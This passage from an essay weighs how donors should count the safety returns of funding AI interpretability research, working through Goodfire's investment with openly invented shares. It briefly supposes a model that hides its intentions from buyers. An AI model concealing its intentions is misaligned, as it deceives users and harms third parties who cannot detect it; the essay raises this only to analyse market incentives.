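Donors should also be careful about counting commercial value because investors may fund a profitable project anyway, in which case the grant causes little of the benefit. Nielsen argues that markets are good at providing safety when customers suffer the harm quickly and obviously. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, other manufacturers soon learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do worse when the harm falls on other people, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure.

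A chatbot's false statements resemble the airliner case, because customers notice them and complain. Companies have much less commercial reason to fix a model that hides its intentions, since the buyer may never find out and the victims may be people who never used it. So a donor who favors research for its commercial value may end up funding the work that least needs donations.

### Does venture money count as a safety return?

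Goodfire has raised $207 million from investors. A donor who supported earlier interpretability research might claim some of that money as a return, arguing that the grants helped attract private money to safety. The claim depends on how much of the investment pays for safety work that would not otherwise happen. Nobody has published that share, so the next table uses two invented shares.

Goodfire may also have hired people who would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere. Suppose ten researchers left such jobs, and each would have done $1 million worth of safety work a year, including computing, for three years. The table subtracts that $30 million.

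| | 10% buys new safety work | 30% buys new safety work |
|---|---|---|
| New safety work at Goodfire | $20.7 million | $62.1 million |
| Safety work lost elsewhere | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net change | −$9.3 million | $32.1 million |

With these numbers, Goodfire increases total safety work only if more than 14.5% of its funding goes to new safety work. The loss may be smaller than $30 million, since the researchers' former employers can hire replacements. If the replacements do two-thirds as much safety work, the loss falls to $10 million and both results become positive. If a researcher continues the same safety project at Goodfire, that work counts as neither a gain nor a loss, because it would have happened anyway.

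The return also depends on whose spending is counted. Suppose charities spent $10 million on the research that led to Goodfire. In the 30% case, the net gain of $32.1 million comes to $3.21 of extra safety work per philanthropic dollar, or about 15 cents per dollar if all $217 million of funding is counted.

A charity has reason to care about the first figure, because investors would probably not have given their money to charity instead. A government deciding whether society puts too much into interpretability needs the second, since investors' money and researchers' time both have other uses.

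The $3.21 figure holds only if Goodfire would never have existed without the charities, and the evidence for that is weak. If the grants raised the chance of such a company by only 25 percentage points, the expected gain is about $8 million, or 80 cents per philanthropic dollar. That would be in addition to any safety benefits of the original research.

A donor who claims credit for the safety work also has to accept some responsibility for the rest of the company. In the 30% case, about $145 million pays for other things, including a platform that Goodfire advertises as a way to make models more capable. Any resulting capability gain belongs in C, multiplied by the same 25% and by the donor's *h*. A donor who thinks *h* is high could find that the result outweighs the extra safety work.

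A donor can use spending to estimate how much effort went into safety, but S depends on what that effort achieved. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, for example, had disappointing results.

Nielsen has suggested a venture fund that invests only in protective technology, perhaps financed partly by taxes on the harm other technologies cause. Such a fund could require its companies to report how much they spend on safety work and where they hired the people doing it. Donors could then replace the invented 10% and 30% with real figures.
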